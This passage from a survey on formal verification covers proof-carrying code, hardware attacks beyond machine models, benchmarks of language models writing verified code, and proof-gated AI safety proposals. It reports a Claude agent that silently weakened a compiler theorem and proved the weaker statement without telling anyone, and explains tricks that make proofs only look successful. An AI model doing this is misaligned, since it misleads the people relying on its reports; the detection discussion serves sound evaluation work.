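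A programmer then tested the library by fuzzing, or running it on huge numbers of automatically varied inputs to make it fail. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (To Proof Maintenance & Beyond!) reports the results. The programmer removed all theorems and documentation before giving the code to a Claude agent, so that the agent would not give up early on learning that the code had been proved correct. He also removed an optional link to the original C library.

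The agent ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including decompression and the code that unpacks ZIP and tar archives. It used several tools that detect memory errors, and wrote 48 attack files by hand, based on known vulnerabilities in zlib. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in the Lean application code, but it did find two other bugs.

One bug was in Lean's runtime, in the C++ function that allocates memory for arrays. The function adds 24 bytes of overhead to the requested size. On a 64-bit machine, a request for nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes makes this sum wrap around to a small number, so the program gets a tiny block of memory and may then write far past its end. The bug affected every version of Lean 4 up to that time. Any program that allocated a byte array depended on this function, regardless of what had been proved about the program.

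The other bug was in the code that reads ZIP archives, which had no theorems. The code read the file size stated in the archive and tried to allocate that much memory without checking the size. A 156-byte archive with a stated size of several exabytes crashed the program, whereas the ordinary `unzip` program first compares the stated size with the actual file. A false size in an archive could also trigger the runtime bug, so the missing check exposed both.

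The blog post compares this result to the Csmith study, where CompCert's bugs also lay outside its proof. The comparison is only partly fair, because Csmith's tests checked for wrong results, while the lean-zip tests checked mainly for crashes and memory errors. The round-trip theorem applies to files that lean-zip compressed itself, but most of the fuzzers' files were damaged or malicious. The Lean language provided most of the protection against those files, since it either proves that an array access is within bounds or checks it at run time. The unverified archive code had the same protection, and although it crashed, it did not itself corrupt memory. The tests are therefore good evidence for writing such libraries in a memory-safe language, but weaker evidence for the value of the theorem.

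### What the machine model leaves out

Even if every line of trusted code is correct, a proof covers only what its model describes. Appel's machine state contains registers and memory but no clock, so a proof in his model does not cover how fast a program runs.

A program's running time can reveal secrets. Suppose a program compares a guess with a 16-byte password one byte at a time and stops at the first difference. In the model, it gives the same answers as a program that always compares all 16 bytes. But an attacker who measures the time precisely can tell how many leading bytes are right, and so find the password one byte at a time. This takes at most 16 × 256 = 4,096 guesses, while trying every password could take about 3.4 × 10³⁸.

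A more detailed model can rule out many timing leaks. De Moura's essay describes the usual requirement for cryptographic code, that secrets must not affect which branch the program takes or which memory addresses it uses. If the model records branches and addresses, one can state and prove this requirement. The proof still assumes that the time an instruction takes does not depend on its data, which is false for some instructions on some chips.

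Processors also do things that their instruction manuals leave out. To save time, they predict which way a branch will go and start running the instructions that follow. If the prediction was wrong, they undo the changes to registers and memory, but traces remain in the cache, a small, fast copy of recently used memory. The Spectre attacks, disclosed in 2018, use these traces to read secrets. A program may test an index before using it, so that in the model it never reads outside an array, but a real processor can perform the forbidden read before the test has finished.

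Finally, hardware can fail. The last line of Appel's rule for a load, m′ = m, means that reading memory never changes it. On some memory chips, however, reading the same locations many times in quick succession can flip bits in neighbouring ones, an effect called Rowhammer. A program could then change memory that it never writes to, and its safety proof would still be valid.

Random memory errors can be enough for an attack to succeed. In 2003, Appel and Sudhakar Govindavajhala wrote a Java program that passed Java's type checks and filled memory with carefully arranged data. They heated the computer's memory chips with a lamp to cause errors. A single flipped bit in the program's data gave the program control of the Java virtual machine about 70% of the time. They pointed out that the same attack would work against PCC. Error-correcting memory, which repairs single flipped bits, is one of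 the simplest defences.

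## Language models as writers of code and proofs

Necula and Lee designed PCC for producers the consumer has no reason to trust, and a language model is a good example. It can write code and proofs quickly, but it makes mistakes, often in arguments that look convincing. If the model writes an invalid proof, the checker rejects it, and only the time spent on the attempt is lost. A proof that passes is as good as an expert's, even if the model needed a hundred tries to find it. With ordinary generated code, somebody has to find the model's mistakes by reading or testing the code.

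Models can also find loop invariants and write long proofs, the work that kept most producers from using PCC. Certifying compilers did this work only for properties the source language already guaranteed, whereas a model can attempt to prove any property someone states.

### Generating, checking and repairing

Ye, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *VERINA*, give the example of a function that removes the element at position k from an array s, where positions start at 0. Its specification, in simplified notation, is

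```
precondition:   k < size(s)
postcondition:  size(result) = size(s) − 1
                and result[i] = s[i]      for every i < k
                and result[i] = s[i + 1]  for every later i in result
```

If s is [1, 2, 3, 4, 5] and k is 2, the result must be [1, 2, 4, 5]. To test whether a model can write the proof, one gives it the specification, the code, and a theorem stating that the code meets the specification, with `sorry` in place of the proof. The model writes a proof and Lean compiles the file. If the proof fails, Lean reports the faulty line and the problem, and the model revises the proof for Lean to check again.

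*VeriSoftBench* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this loop in which the model writes eight candidate proofs of each theorem, and Lean has up to 300 seconds to check each one. The model can try to repair each failed candidate up to three times. Each time, it receives the error message, the lines that caused it, and the proof state, which lists the available facts and what remains to be proved. The theorem counts as solved if any of these attempts, at most 32, passes.

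Ye and colleagues found that, with the same number of attempts, models that repaired their proofs using Lean's error messages did better than models that started afresh each time. The best prover they tested proved 11.2% of their theorems in one attempt, and 64 rounds of repair raised the success rate to as much as 20.1%.

The checker's result can also serve as a reward in training. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, a program scores each one, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. A proof checker can give 1 to a valid proof and 0 to anything else, whereas an incomplete set of tests can give a high score to a wrong program. But a model learns nothing from a theorem if all its attempts score 0, as they often do on hard theorems.

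### Five tests of verified code generation

VERINA, by Ye and colleagues, has 189 short programming tasks in Lean. *CLEVER* (Thakur, Lee and colleagues, 2025) has 161 problems, also in Lean. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) has 12,504 specifications in Lean, Dafny, and Verus, a verifier for Rust programs. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) specifies the same 77 classical algorithms in all three languages. Xin and colleagues took 500 theorems from 23 existing Lean projects, which include compilers, type systems and cryptographic protocols.

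| Test | What the model receives | What counts as success | First results |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA (proof task) | description, code and specification | a complete proof that the code meets the specification | 4.9% in one attempt (OpenAI's o3) |
| CLEVER | description in English | a specification provably equivalent to a hidden one, and code that provably meets the hidden one | 1 of 161 |
| Vericoding benchmark | specification | code that passes verification | Dafny 82%, Verus 44%, Lean 27% |
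| AlgoVeri | specification | code that passes verification | Dafny 40.3%, Verus 24.7%, Lean 7.8% |
| VeriSoftBench | theorem and definitions from its project | a complete proof | 41.0% (Gemini-3-Pro) |

VERINA tests models on writing code and specifications as well as proofs. In 2025, o3 was the best general-purpose model at all three tasks. It wrote correct code for 72.6% of the problems but was by far weakest at proofs.

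Dafny and Verus send most verification conditions to an automatic solver, so the model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants, whereas in Lean it has to write the proof. This probably explains much of the difference between the languages. The vericoding benchmark alone would be weak evidence for that, because its problems differ between languages, but AlgoVeri ranks the languages in the same order using identical specifications.

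Scores on some of these tests have since risen a lot. Harmonic's *Aristotle Learns to Code* reports that by December 2025 the company's prover, Aristotle, had proved 160 of VERINA's 189 theorems and shown 23 others to be false. In May 2026, Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Reaches State‑of‑the‑Art Across the Leading Formal Reasoning Benchmarks* reported a score of 100% for the company's prover, Aleph, and said the VERINA team had confirmed it. If 23 of the theorems are false, that score must count disproofs as successes, unless Aleph worked on a corrected version.

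CLEVER had more serious faults. In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) ran three coding agents on the benchmark and found that 80 of its 161 hidden specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted all of these findings. A faulty specification can make success impossible, because a correct program may not satisfy it. Two problems also depended on open conjectures in number theory.

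The best agent solved 59 of the 161 problems under CLEVER's own rules. An agent using GPT-5.4 wrote code and proved it correct for 72 (92.3%) of the 78 problems where both the specification and the rest of the task were sound. The original experiments used older models and allowed only ten minutes per problem, so better models do not explain the whole improvement. Still, CLEVER is now too easy to show which of the strongest agents is better.

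Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph proved 94% of a separate set of 100 VeriSoftBench theorems. The best result on that set in Xin and colleagues' paper was Aristotle's 69%. These theorems come with the statements of all earlier lemmas in the same file, which makes them much easier to prove. Gemini-3-Pro proved 65% of them with those statements and 41% without. Aleph's score therefore can't be compared with scores on the full 500 theorems.

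### Splitting a theorem into lemmas

A model that fails to prove a theorem directly may succeed by splitting it into lemmas, smaller theorems that together imply the original. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Goedel-Code-Prover*, trained a model with 8 billion parameters, small by current standards, to do both jobs. They give a proposed split of a theorem G into lemmas L₁ to Lₖ a score between 0 and 1:

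```
score = v × max(1 − D / d(G), 0)
D     = T × log( exp(d(L₁)/T) + ... + exp(d(Lₖ)/T) )
```

Here d roughly measures a statement's difficulty by counting its logical and program operators. D combines the lemmas' counts into a number slightly above the largest count, and the constant T controls how much the smaller lemmas matter. A split therefore scores well only if its hardest lemma is much simpler than G.

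The factor v is 1 if the split passes two tests and 0 otherwise. Lean must accept a proof that the lemmas imply G, and a program that tries random inputs must find no counterexample to any lemma. Without the second test, the model could propose a false lemma that makes G easy to prove but can't itself be proved.

Li and colleagues give the example of a function that finds the only element appearing once in a list where all the others appear twice. The theorem about this function has 18 operators, and one way of splitting it gives two lemmas, with 7 and 8 operators. If T is 1, D is about 8.3 and the score is 0.54.

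With this score, a split can earn a partial reward before its lemmas are proved, which solves the problem of rewards that are almost always 0. Li and colleagues use the score to train the model to split theorems by reinforcement learning. To keep the model good at proving lemmas, they train it to imitate successful proofs. After training, the model repeatedly splits the largest remaining part of the theorem, then tries to prove every lemma with the usual loop of checking and repair.

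The system proved 68.8% of the theorems in VERINA, 54.0% in CLEVER and 62.3% in AlgoVeri's Lean version. It received finished code in all three cases, so these figures measure only its ability to write proofs. It also found counterexamples to 23 of VERINA's theorems, the same number as Aristotle did. If those 23 theorems are false, it proved 130 of the 166 that could be true. A typical proof had 8 to 17 lemmas and 130 to 167 lines.

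Splitting accounts for most of this success. Gemini-3-Flash proved 19.6% of VERINA's theorems directly, but 54.4% when GPT-5.2-Pro split them first. Reinforcement learning raised the trained model's score by only 1.1 to 3.2 percentage points after it had learned from examples written by larger models. The best earlier prover in the comparison reached 23.8% over the three tests, though Li and colleagues did not give the systems equal computing power.

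### Why software is harder than mathematics

In mathematics, models now write machine-checked proofs on a very large scale. According to HeadTopics, the Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge found with Claude has more than 17 million lines. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph prover* reports that by August 2026 the prover had proved all 672 theorems in PutnamBench, a collection from a difficult university competition, at an average cost of about $74 each.

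Skill at proving mathematical theorems carries over only partly to proving software correct. Most mathematical theorems use definitions from Mathlib, which models have seen many times in training. A software project has its own definitions, and they build on each other. In VeriSoftBench, the average theorem depends directly or indirectly on about 38 definitions and lemmas from other files in its project, while a PutnamBench theorem depends on none. Li and colleagues add that textbooks and online discussions contain many mathematical arguments, but hardly anyone explains in ordinary language how to prove a program correct. Models therefore have few examples of how to divide such a proof into steps.

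Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to prove mathematical theorems, solved only 5.6% of VeriSoftBench. Gemini-3-Pro did best, solving 41.0% when Xin and colleagues gave it the relevant definitions and lemmas, and 34.8% when they gave it as much of the whole project as would fit in the prompt. Finding the relevant material is therefore only part of the difficulty. These models are from late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better.

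In VeriSoftBench, 71% of Gemini's successful proofs split into cases or used induction, compared with 38% in VERINA. A single automatic command was enough for 13% of its successful VERINA proofs, but for none in VeriSoftBench.

### A correctness proof for a compiler pass

Paraskevopoulou (2026), in *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)*, describes a much larger proof than those in the tests. It concerns CertiCoq, a compiler for programs written in Rocq. One pass of this compiler gives every intermediate result a name, so that it turns `f(g(x))` into

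```
let y = g(x) in f(y)
```

Under the theorem, if the original program finishes with some value, the translated program finishes with a corresponding value. Experts had spent several months on such a proof for a closely related pass, but an attempt to adapt it by hand had stalled.

Paraskevopoulou gave the task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, running Claude Opus 4.6. The agent first tried to complete the abandoned attempt but got stuck, repeating similar failed steps. It then started over, with instructions to follow the experts' proof of the related pass. About 96 hours later it had a complete proof of 7,783 lines, compared with 5,294 for the experts' proof.

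The agent sometimes worked alone for hours, but Paraskevopoulou planned the stages, chose which case to tackle next, explained a few steps in words and reviewed the results. Two commands near the end of one file also had to be fixed by hand. Nobody recorded how many hours this supervision took, so we can't calculate how much human work the agent saved. The experts also had to invent the proof method, which the agent could then copy.

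Several problems slowed the work. The agent's first version of the main theorem was too weak to use for parts of a larger program, and the agent corrected it only after Paraskevopoulou pointed this out. It also wrongly assumed that two variables always had different names. It had no access to Rocq's proof state, so it had to recompile whole files to check whether a change worked. In long sessions, it lost track of what it had done and had to reread the files.

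The most serious failure concerned programs that run forever. The experts had shown for their pass that the translated program takes at least as many steps as the original, so if the original never ends, neither does the translation. This is false for the new pass because the compiler counts three steps for applying one variable to another before translation and only two after it. When the agent reached this problem, it removed the condition about steps from the statement and proved what was left, without telling anyone. Rocq accepted the proof because the weaker statement was true. The change was discovered only when the final theorem required the missing condition. The agent found the counterexample that explains the problem, but the finished proof covers only programs that end.

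### Whole projects and systems software

In *Trustworthy Software Project Generation*, Fang and Xiong (2026) had an agent using Claude Opus 4.7 build a complete interpreter for the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. The agent worked without human help once it had the requirements. It split the program into a core that calculates the machine's next state and a small outer part for input and output. It wrote the core in Rocq with specifications and proofs, extracted it as C++, and wrote the outer part directly in C++.

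For the JALR instruction, which jumps to a calculated address, the agent proved that the program stores the right return address, that the new address is correct and even, and that nothing else in the machine changes. The whole job took less than 30 minutes and produced 1,859 lines of Rocq, from which the extraction tool generated 2,848 lines of C++. The interpreter passed 265 tests and ran on 98 million automatically varied inputs without crashing or hanging.

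The guarantee covers only the interpreter's core and holds only if the extraction tool is correct. The agent also chose which properties to prove, and a model wrote the 265 tests, so the same misunderstanding of the requirements could affect both.

The agent did not complete verification in 30 minutes when it used Dafny instead of Rocq. Fang and Xiong think Rocq helped because a failed proof shows exactly what remains to be proved, while Dafny's solver often ran out of time. If they are right, automatic solvers help most on short problems, like those in AlgoVeri, and become harder to work with as programs grow. But Fang and Xiong compared only one run of each.

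The work on SymCrypt by Ho and colleagues is much larger, but people reviewed what the agents wrote. For operating systems and similar software, most of the evidence comes from models re-proving theorems that people had proved. Paraskevopoulou cites a 2025 study by Qin and colleagues in which models proved 38% of a sample of theorems about FSCQ, a verified file system. Microsoft's *About the Leaderboard* describes a newer test, VeruSAGE-Bench, with 849 proof tasks from eight verified systems, including operating-system kernels and distributed systems. Its tasks average about 950 lines of code, compared with about 30 in an earlier test for the same language.

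### When the code changes

Programmers often refactor code, which means reorganising it without changing what it does. A proof can stop working after such a change even though the theorem is still true. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) measured how often this happens. They made 458 altered versions of programs from VERINA and used Lean to prove that each gives the same results as the original. They then checked the old proofs, unchanged, against the new programs.

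One change moves the body of a function into a helper function:

```
before:   lastDigit(n) = n mod 10

after:    helper(n)    = n mod 10
          lastDigit(n) = helper(n)
```

If `lastDigit(n)` is redefined as `helper(n)` instead of `n mod 10`, a proof that begins by replacing `lastDigit(n)` with its definition fails at the next step. Only 2% of VERINA's human-written proofs still worked after this kind of change, compared with 10 to 25% of those written by three specialised models. Swapping the two branches of an `if` and negating its test broke fewer proofs, with two thirds of the human-written ones and at least 87% of the models' still working.

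When moving code into helpers breaks a proof, the repair is usually easy. For 139 such failures, Mandiga and Li added the helper's name to an existing command in the proof, which fixed 109 of them. The results come from short programs and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they may not hold for large projects. They also cover only changes that preserve behaviour. If a change alters what the program does, the theorem may become false, and a model may have to find a new proof or report that none exists.

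The consumer is safe in either case, because it checks the proof against the code it actually receives. Language models reduce the time the producer spends fixing broken proofs.

### Proofs that only look successful

A model can appear to succeed without proving what it was supposed to prove. Evaluators have to detect this, especially in training, where any trick that earns the reward becomes more common.

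The simplest trick is to leave out part of the proof. Lean compiles a file that contains `sorry` with only a warning, so Ye and colleagues count any such proof as a failure. Searching the final proof for the word can miss a gap in a lemma from another file. Such a gap still shows up in Lean's list of the axioms that a theorem depends on, because `sorry` works by adding an axiom called `sorryAx`.

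The same list reveals any other axiom a model has added to assume what it should prove. Li and colleagues accept only Lean's three standard axioms and reject proofs that rely on native evaluation, the feature that allowed the false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Mandiga and Li checked the axioms used in all 458 of their equivalence proofs and all 423 proofs that survived refactoring, and found none beyond the standard three.

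Weakened statements are harder to catch because the proof is complete and uses no unusual axioms. The tool comparator deals with them by taking the statement from the consumer, who writes a file containing the theorem without a proof and lists the permitted axioms. The producer supplies another file with the same theorem and a proof. According to Lean's language reference, comparator checks the proof and confirms that the two statements match. Lean's public leaderboard for AI provers uses comparator to check every submission.

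With comparator, a weakened lemma inside the proof does no harm as long as the final theorem is the intended one. In Paraskevopoulou's project, the final theorem exposed the change for the same reason. If the agent had also been free to alter that theorem, only a careful reader would have noticed the change.

A model that writes both the code and the specification can make the proof trivial by writing a specification that repeats the code. When VERINA tests code, specification and proof together, it therefore requires the model to prove that its code meets a specification supplied by the benchmark.

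Even a fixed theorem can allow an empty success. In CLEVER, the model shows that its specification P is equivalent to the hidden specification Q by proving

```
for every program f:
    (f satisfies P on every input)  if and only if
    (f satisfies Q on every input)
```

If no program satisfies P or Q, the statement "f satisfies P if and only if f satisfies Q" is true for every f because both sides are false, even when P and Q are unrelated. Sosso and colleagues found two such proofs among Claude's successes. They suggest comparing P and Q separately for each input, or requiring a working program that satisfies each of them.

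## Whether the specification says what was meant

When a checker accepts a proof, we know that the program satisfies a formula, but not whether the formula expresses what its author wanted. No proof can settle that, because a proof connects one formal statement to another, and people's wishes usually exist only in their heads or in a few sentences of English. If someone writes the wishes down in logic, the result is another formula, and the same doubt applies to it. Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, adds that such mistakes can still be found, since one concrete case that the formula allows and its author would have rejected shows that the formula is wrong.

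### Sorting and compression

Suppose that a program has to sort a list of numbers, and that its specification is

```
for every i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

A program that ignores its input and returns the empty list satisfies this, because an empty list has no two numbers in the wrong order. The specification doesn't mention the input, so we have to add a connection between the two. We might require the output to contain the same numbers as the input, but then a program could turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3] and lose a 3. The output has to be a permutation of the input, which means that every number occurs equally often in both:

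```
output is a permutation of input
and for every i < j, output[i] ≤ output[j]
```

For any list of numbers, exactly one output now satisfies the specification. If the program sorts customer records by surname, the specification still allows two people called Smith to come out in either order. To guarantee that they stay in their original order, the specification needs another condition.

The main theorem of lean-zip, the compression library that Claude wrote and verified, has a similar gap. The theorem is that decompressing a compressed file returns the original. Two programs that both return their input unchanged would also satisfy it, so it doesn't imply that compressed files are smaller or that other software can read them. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* mentions further theorems for raw DEFLATE data and gzip files, but these are also round trips, so programs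 that change nothing would satisfy them too.

Ruling out such programs requires a theorem that connects the compressed data to the DEFLATE format. *Lean 4 Roundtrip Proof Patterns*, a set of instructions for a coding agent, describes theorems of this kind. It appears to come from lean-zip, though it doesn't name the project. The theorems use a separate decoder that works on a list of bits. For each block, the decoder reads one bit that marks whether the block is the last and two that give its type, then decodes the contents. For each compression method, a theorem describes the bits that the compressor produces. An ordinary file is not a sequence of these blocks, so a compressor that returned it unchanged would not satisfy the theorems.

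People then have to compare the bit-level decoder with the published standard. Senjak (2018) had already formalised the DEFLATE standard in Coq and proved that a compressor and a decompressor for it are inverses. But the standard leaves some cases open, which Nayuki, a programmer who wrote a decompressor from the document alone, discusses in *Unspecified edge cases in the DEFLATE standard*. Decompressing files made by other programs is a useful extra test, because it can expose a misreading of the format that lean-zip's compressor and decompressor share.

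### How specifications go wrong

The specifications in both examples are too weak, so a useless program can have a valid proof. Other specifications are impossible to satisfy. Shashank gives a prompt for an online shop's checkout function. Shipping is free from $50, and adding items must never lower the amount charged. A cart worth $49.99 costs $54.98 with shipping, and a cart worth $50.00 costs $50.00, so no program can follow both rules. Three language models identified the conflict, and each resolved it differently. The models wrote between 134 and 745 tests per program, and their programs passed all but one of these tests, although each program broke one of the rules.

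With a proof checker, nobody could have completed a proof for any of the three programs. A contradiction is more dangerous in a precondition, because anything follows from a false assumption. If the precondition is that a list is empty and has a first element, every program satisfies every postcondition. *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?* reports that researchers verifying Rabia, a protocol that lets several computers agree on a result, found an inconsistency that two separate tools had missed in an earlier published formal verification.

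A specification can also be wrong about the program's environment. In one of Shashank's documents, the circuit that supplies data to a hardware queue must not add anything while the queue is full. A language model wrote this rule as an assumption. Two of the properties it had written were then true only because the assumption ruled out the situations they describe. If the supplying circuit breaks the rule, the proof no longer applies.

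Finally, a specification may leave out something that matters. The sorting specification doesn't limit how long the program takes. Lean-zip's archive reader crashed on a false file size because no theorems had been proved about it. To Proof Maintenance & Beyond! calls this fault "a missing specification". Most specifications also cover only a program's result, so they don't rule out leaking secrets through its running time.

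### Specifications written by language models

If models write the code and the proofs, the specification is the main thing left for people to write. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?*, tested whether models can write that too. They used HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python exercises. Each of six models received the English description and a correct program, and had to write a specification in Rocq. To test it, the researchers inserted an example input and its correct output, and asked Gemini 3 Pro Preview to prove the resulting statement. There were about 756 examples per exercise. Experts also wrote specifications for all the exercises, which took several person-weeks. The table shows how many of the 164 specifications passed each stage:

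| Author | Compiles | First example proved | All examples proved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 128 | 100 | 46 |
| GPT-5 | 110 | 76 | 25 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 98 | 74 | 24 |
| GPT-4o | 24 | 20 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 32 | 25 | 3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 13 | 7 | 2 |
| Human experts | – | 124 | 50 |

The prover could handle only 50 of the experts' specifications (last row), so Gemini's 46 is close to the highest score anyone could have expected. A specification that failed the last stage may be wrong, or the prover may have been too weak.

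The three best models' 156 compilation failures are easier to interpret. In 45% of them, the model mixed up types that Rocq treats as distinct, such as natural numbers and integers. Another 22% lacked an import, and 17% contained a recursive function whose termination Rocq could not verify. These mistakes do little harm because Rocq rejects the file.

A specification that compiles but has the wrong meaning is worse than one that doesn't compile. Claude 4.5 Opus wrote one for a function that returns the first of the longest strings in a list. It required every position where the chosen string appears to be no later than every position of any string of the same length. In the list ["a", "a"], the string "a" appears at positions 0 and 1, so the specification requires 1 ≤ 0 and no answer can satisfy it.

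In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast*, Fan, Tran and colleagues (2026) gave 303 C functions to three models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Each model received every function with three different descriptions of what the function should do, one in English and two in logic. VeriFast is a verifier that tracks which parts of memory a function may use. In this study, "specification" also includes the hints that VeriFast needs to complete a proof, such as loop invariants and lemmas.

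Of the 2,727 outputs, 31.4% passed verification. Fan and colleagues repaired 354 of the failures by hand and counted 1,652 errors. Only 6% were logic errors, such as a loop invariant that was too weak. Another 23% were syntax or type errors, and the remaining 71% came from leaving out hints that VeriFast needed to check sound reasoning. About half of all the errors came from failing to show that the function had permission to use a piece of memory.

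Wrong hints only make verification fail. A postcondition that is weaker than intended, or a precondition that is stronger, makes verification easier, and the verifier cannot detect the change. Fan and colleagues judged the conditions weaker than intended in 114 of 909 outputs when the description was in English, and in 2 of 1,818 when it was in logic. In 102 outputs, the models also made small edits that changed what the C code did, so any proof would have been about a different program.

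The models in both studies are now old. Shashank used Claude Sonnet 5.5 in November 2026 to formalise requirements for four hardware designs. All 98 of its formal statements were well formed, but only 44 meant the same as Shashank's reference versions. Newer models may now make few of the errors that a compiler catches but still make the ones it can't. Someone who trusted every requirement whose formal version had a proof would have approved 56 of the 244 requirements that faulty designs violated. Shashank deliberately put contradictions and ambiguities into the documents, so these error rates are probably higher than for ordinary requirements.

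### Testing a specification

The simplest remedy is to try the specification on examples, as Yang and colleagues did. Correct examples expose a specification that is too strict, such as the one for the longest string, but exposing one that is too weak takes incorrect examples. For a sorting function, "the output is sorted" accepts every correct output, but it also accepts the empty list as the output for the input [3, 1, 3].

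Yang and colleagues therefore also tested the specifications on ten wrong outputs for each exercise, made by running slightly altered programs. Among the 107 model-written specifications that passed all the correct examples, the test found none that accepted a wrong output. This is encouraging, but the test was lenient because Gemini first predicted whether a specification accepted the wrong output, and tried to prove it only if the prediction was yes.

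A specification is easier to try on examples if it can run as a program. About 40% of the experts' specifications contained recursive functions that Rocq can execute. Yang and colleagues also tested versions without such functions, which were longer, and Gemini proved fewer of the examples with them.

Another remedy is to prove something that should follow from the specification. For sorting, one can try to prove that any two outputs satisfying the specification for the same input are equal. The proof succeeds with the permutation condition and fails without it. Shashank uses a solver to search for two different outputs that a specification allows. In the checkout example, the solver found a price that ends in exactly half a cent, which the rules allow the shop to round either way. The search also showed that Shashank's own reference specification for one of the hardware designs omitted a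 requirement.

The theorem about Zstandard tables in ImperialViolet is a check of this kind. If Langley had miscopied the standard's procedure for building tables, the tables would probably not have had the properties he expected, and the proof would have failed. But a procedure that put the symbols in a different order could produce tables with the same properties and still decode real files incorrectly. Comparing the results with the standard's three sample tables would expose that mistake, but it can't show that the procedure works for all other probabilities.

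One can also change the program and see whether it still satisfies the specification, which is called mutation testing. If we replace lean-zip's compressor and decompressor with programs that return their input, the round-trip theorem still holds, so it doesn't constrain the format. Shashank's reference specifications caught all 28 errors planted in the hardware designs and 71 of 72 in nine programming tasks. These figures are weak evidence of how well mutation finds bad specifications, because Shashank had already used the planted errors to validate the reference specifications.

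One of the programming tasks, saving a file so that a crash could not destroy it, is better evidence. In one altered version, the program told the operating system to write the file to disk before Python had handed over all the data. This version satisfied two specifications that models had written separately, and it passed all the models' tests. Mutation testing can expose a gap like this, but a person has to decide whether it matters. In the checkout task, some undetected changes affected only how the program rounded half a cent.

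### Two independent versions

If two authors formalise the same requirement independently, any difference between their results is worth checking. Shashank had two separate copies of Claude Sonnet 5.5 formalise the requirements for each hardware design. The copies disagreed on 45 requirements, and in every case at least one had made a real error. They agreed on 11, but both were wrong on 2 of those.

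The errors they shared came from an ambiguous sentence. Ambiguity also led to shared errors in a task about gift cards. A card could hold at most $500, and a load of $100 or more earned a $5 bonus. The prompt didn't make clear whether the program should count the bonus when deciding whether to refuse a load. Both formal versions counted it, as did the programs three models wrote. The reference version did not, so Shashank's system wrongly approved a requirement in all three programs.

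Shashank then added another reader and told it to interpret each ambiguous phrase in a way the others had not. Over ten programming tasks, this removed all three wrong approvals, but it also held back 12 of 87 correct ones. A less cautious rule, which Shashank wrote after seeing these results, held back only 3. All the readers were Claude models, which may misread the same sentences in the same way. The study did not test whether people, or models from different companies, would share fewer errors.

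This method also needs a reliable way to compare the two versions. Yang and colleagues tried to prove that 29 specifications written by models were equivalent to ones written by experts, and succeeded for only 9. For 3 more, they could prove only one direction of the equivalence, though they found by reading them that the two versions meant the same thing. Shashank's tools look for a concrete case where the versions differ, which a person can judge without reading any logic.

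### Reviewing the statement instead of the code

People still have to read the specification, but supporters of verification argue that a short specification is much easier to read than the code. De Moura writes in his essay that specifications are also easier to write than optimised programs. He suggests using a slow but obviously correct program as the specification and proving that the fast program gives the same results. For example, `count` could be the specification for binary long division.

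In PCC, one statement covers every program for a processor, so it is practical to carefully review even the 1,865 lines in Appel and colleagues' foundational checker.

Some specifications are short only because they require very little. Fan and colleagues show a 16-line C function that adds a number to the end of a linked list. Its precondition and postcondition take one line each, plus about five lines of definitions. They require only that the function, given a list without loops, returns a list without loops. A function that returned the list unchanged would also satisfy them.

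The opposite view is that a full specification of a large system is long and as likely to contain mistakes as the code. Yang and colleagues write that producing a precise specification often takes more effort than verifying the program. On New York's Canarsie line, the requirements took about half of the engineers' time. The verified programs that Fan and colleagues collected have on average 43 lines of code and 81 lines of specification, though the 81 lines include the hints, which nobody needs to review.

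There is also direct evidence that people overlook mistakes in specifications. About half of CLEVER's specifications turned out to be faulty, although each described only a short function. CompCert's description of the PowerPC processor also contained a mistake. Fan and colleagues had two people judge separately whether each output kept the intended conditions. The judges' agreement was only 0.38 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and Fan and colleagues attributed most of the disagreements to the ambiguity of English.

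Reading a specification instead of the program saves more work for some programs than for others. A specification for sorting is much shorter than a fast sorting program, because sorting is easy to describe but takes some skill to do quickly. Checkout rules are a list of cases, and a program that follows them is hardly longer than the list. Turning the rules into questions for their author doesn't remove the work. For one model's gift-card program, Shashank's system approved 7 requirements and asked 24 questions.

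Large specifications also keep changing. De Moura describes a verified compiler for Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, that has about 200,000 lines of Lean, including proofs. The description of the chip's instructions, which the compiler's correctness depends on, changes several times a week. Each time, someone has to check that the formal version still matches the chip.

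## Proposals to let advanced AI act only with a proof

In Necula and Lee's first experiments, the consumer was an operating-system kernel and the untrusted programs were packet filters of a few dozen instructions. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) proposes a similar arrangement for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most tasks as well as people. The AI could write any program and suggest any action, but computers, laboratories and weapons that could do great harm would act only after checking a proof that the action obeys rules set by people.

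### Contracts that check proofs

The plan has four building blocks:

- Proof-carrying code, in a wider sense than Necula's. It is software that can produce, on demand, a proof that it meets certain specifications, which may cover much more than memory and types.
- Provably compliant hardware, which is a device with a proof that it meets a specification. An example is a graphics processor, the kind of chip that runs most AI, that runs only proof-carrying code.
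- Provable contracts. A provable contract is secure hardware that controls a device and checks each action against a specification before allowing it. The idea generalises smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that make a payment only when agreed conditions are true.
- Provable meta-contracts, which control how people may create or change the other contracts.

Tegmark and Omohundro apply the plan to an attack in which terrorists have an AGI design a deadly virus, pay a laboratory to make its DNA, and release the virus from drones. Under their definitions, an order for DNA might go like this:

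1. People write a contract for the DNA synthesiser, stating which sequences it may make and who may order them, and load it into the machine's secure hardware.
2. An AI designs a sequence and writes a proof that the sequence satisfies the contract.
3. The customer sends the sequence and the proof with a cryptographic signature.
4. The secure hardware works out what has to be true of this sequence, and checks the proof and the signature.
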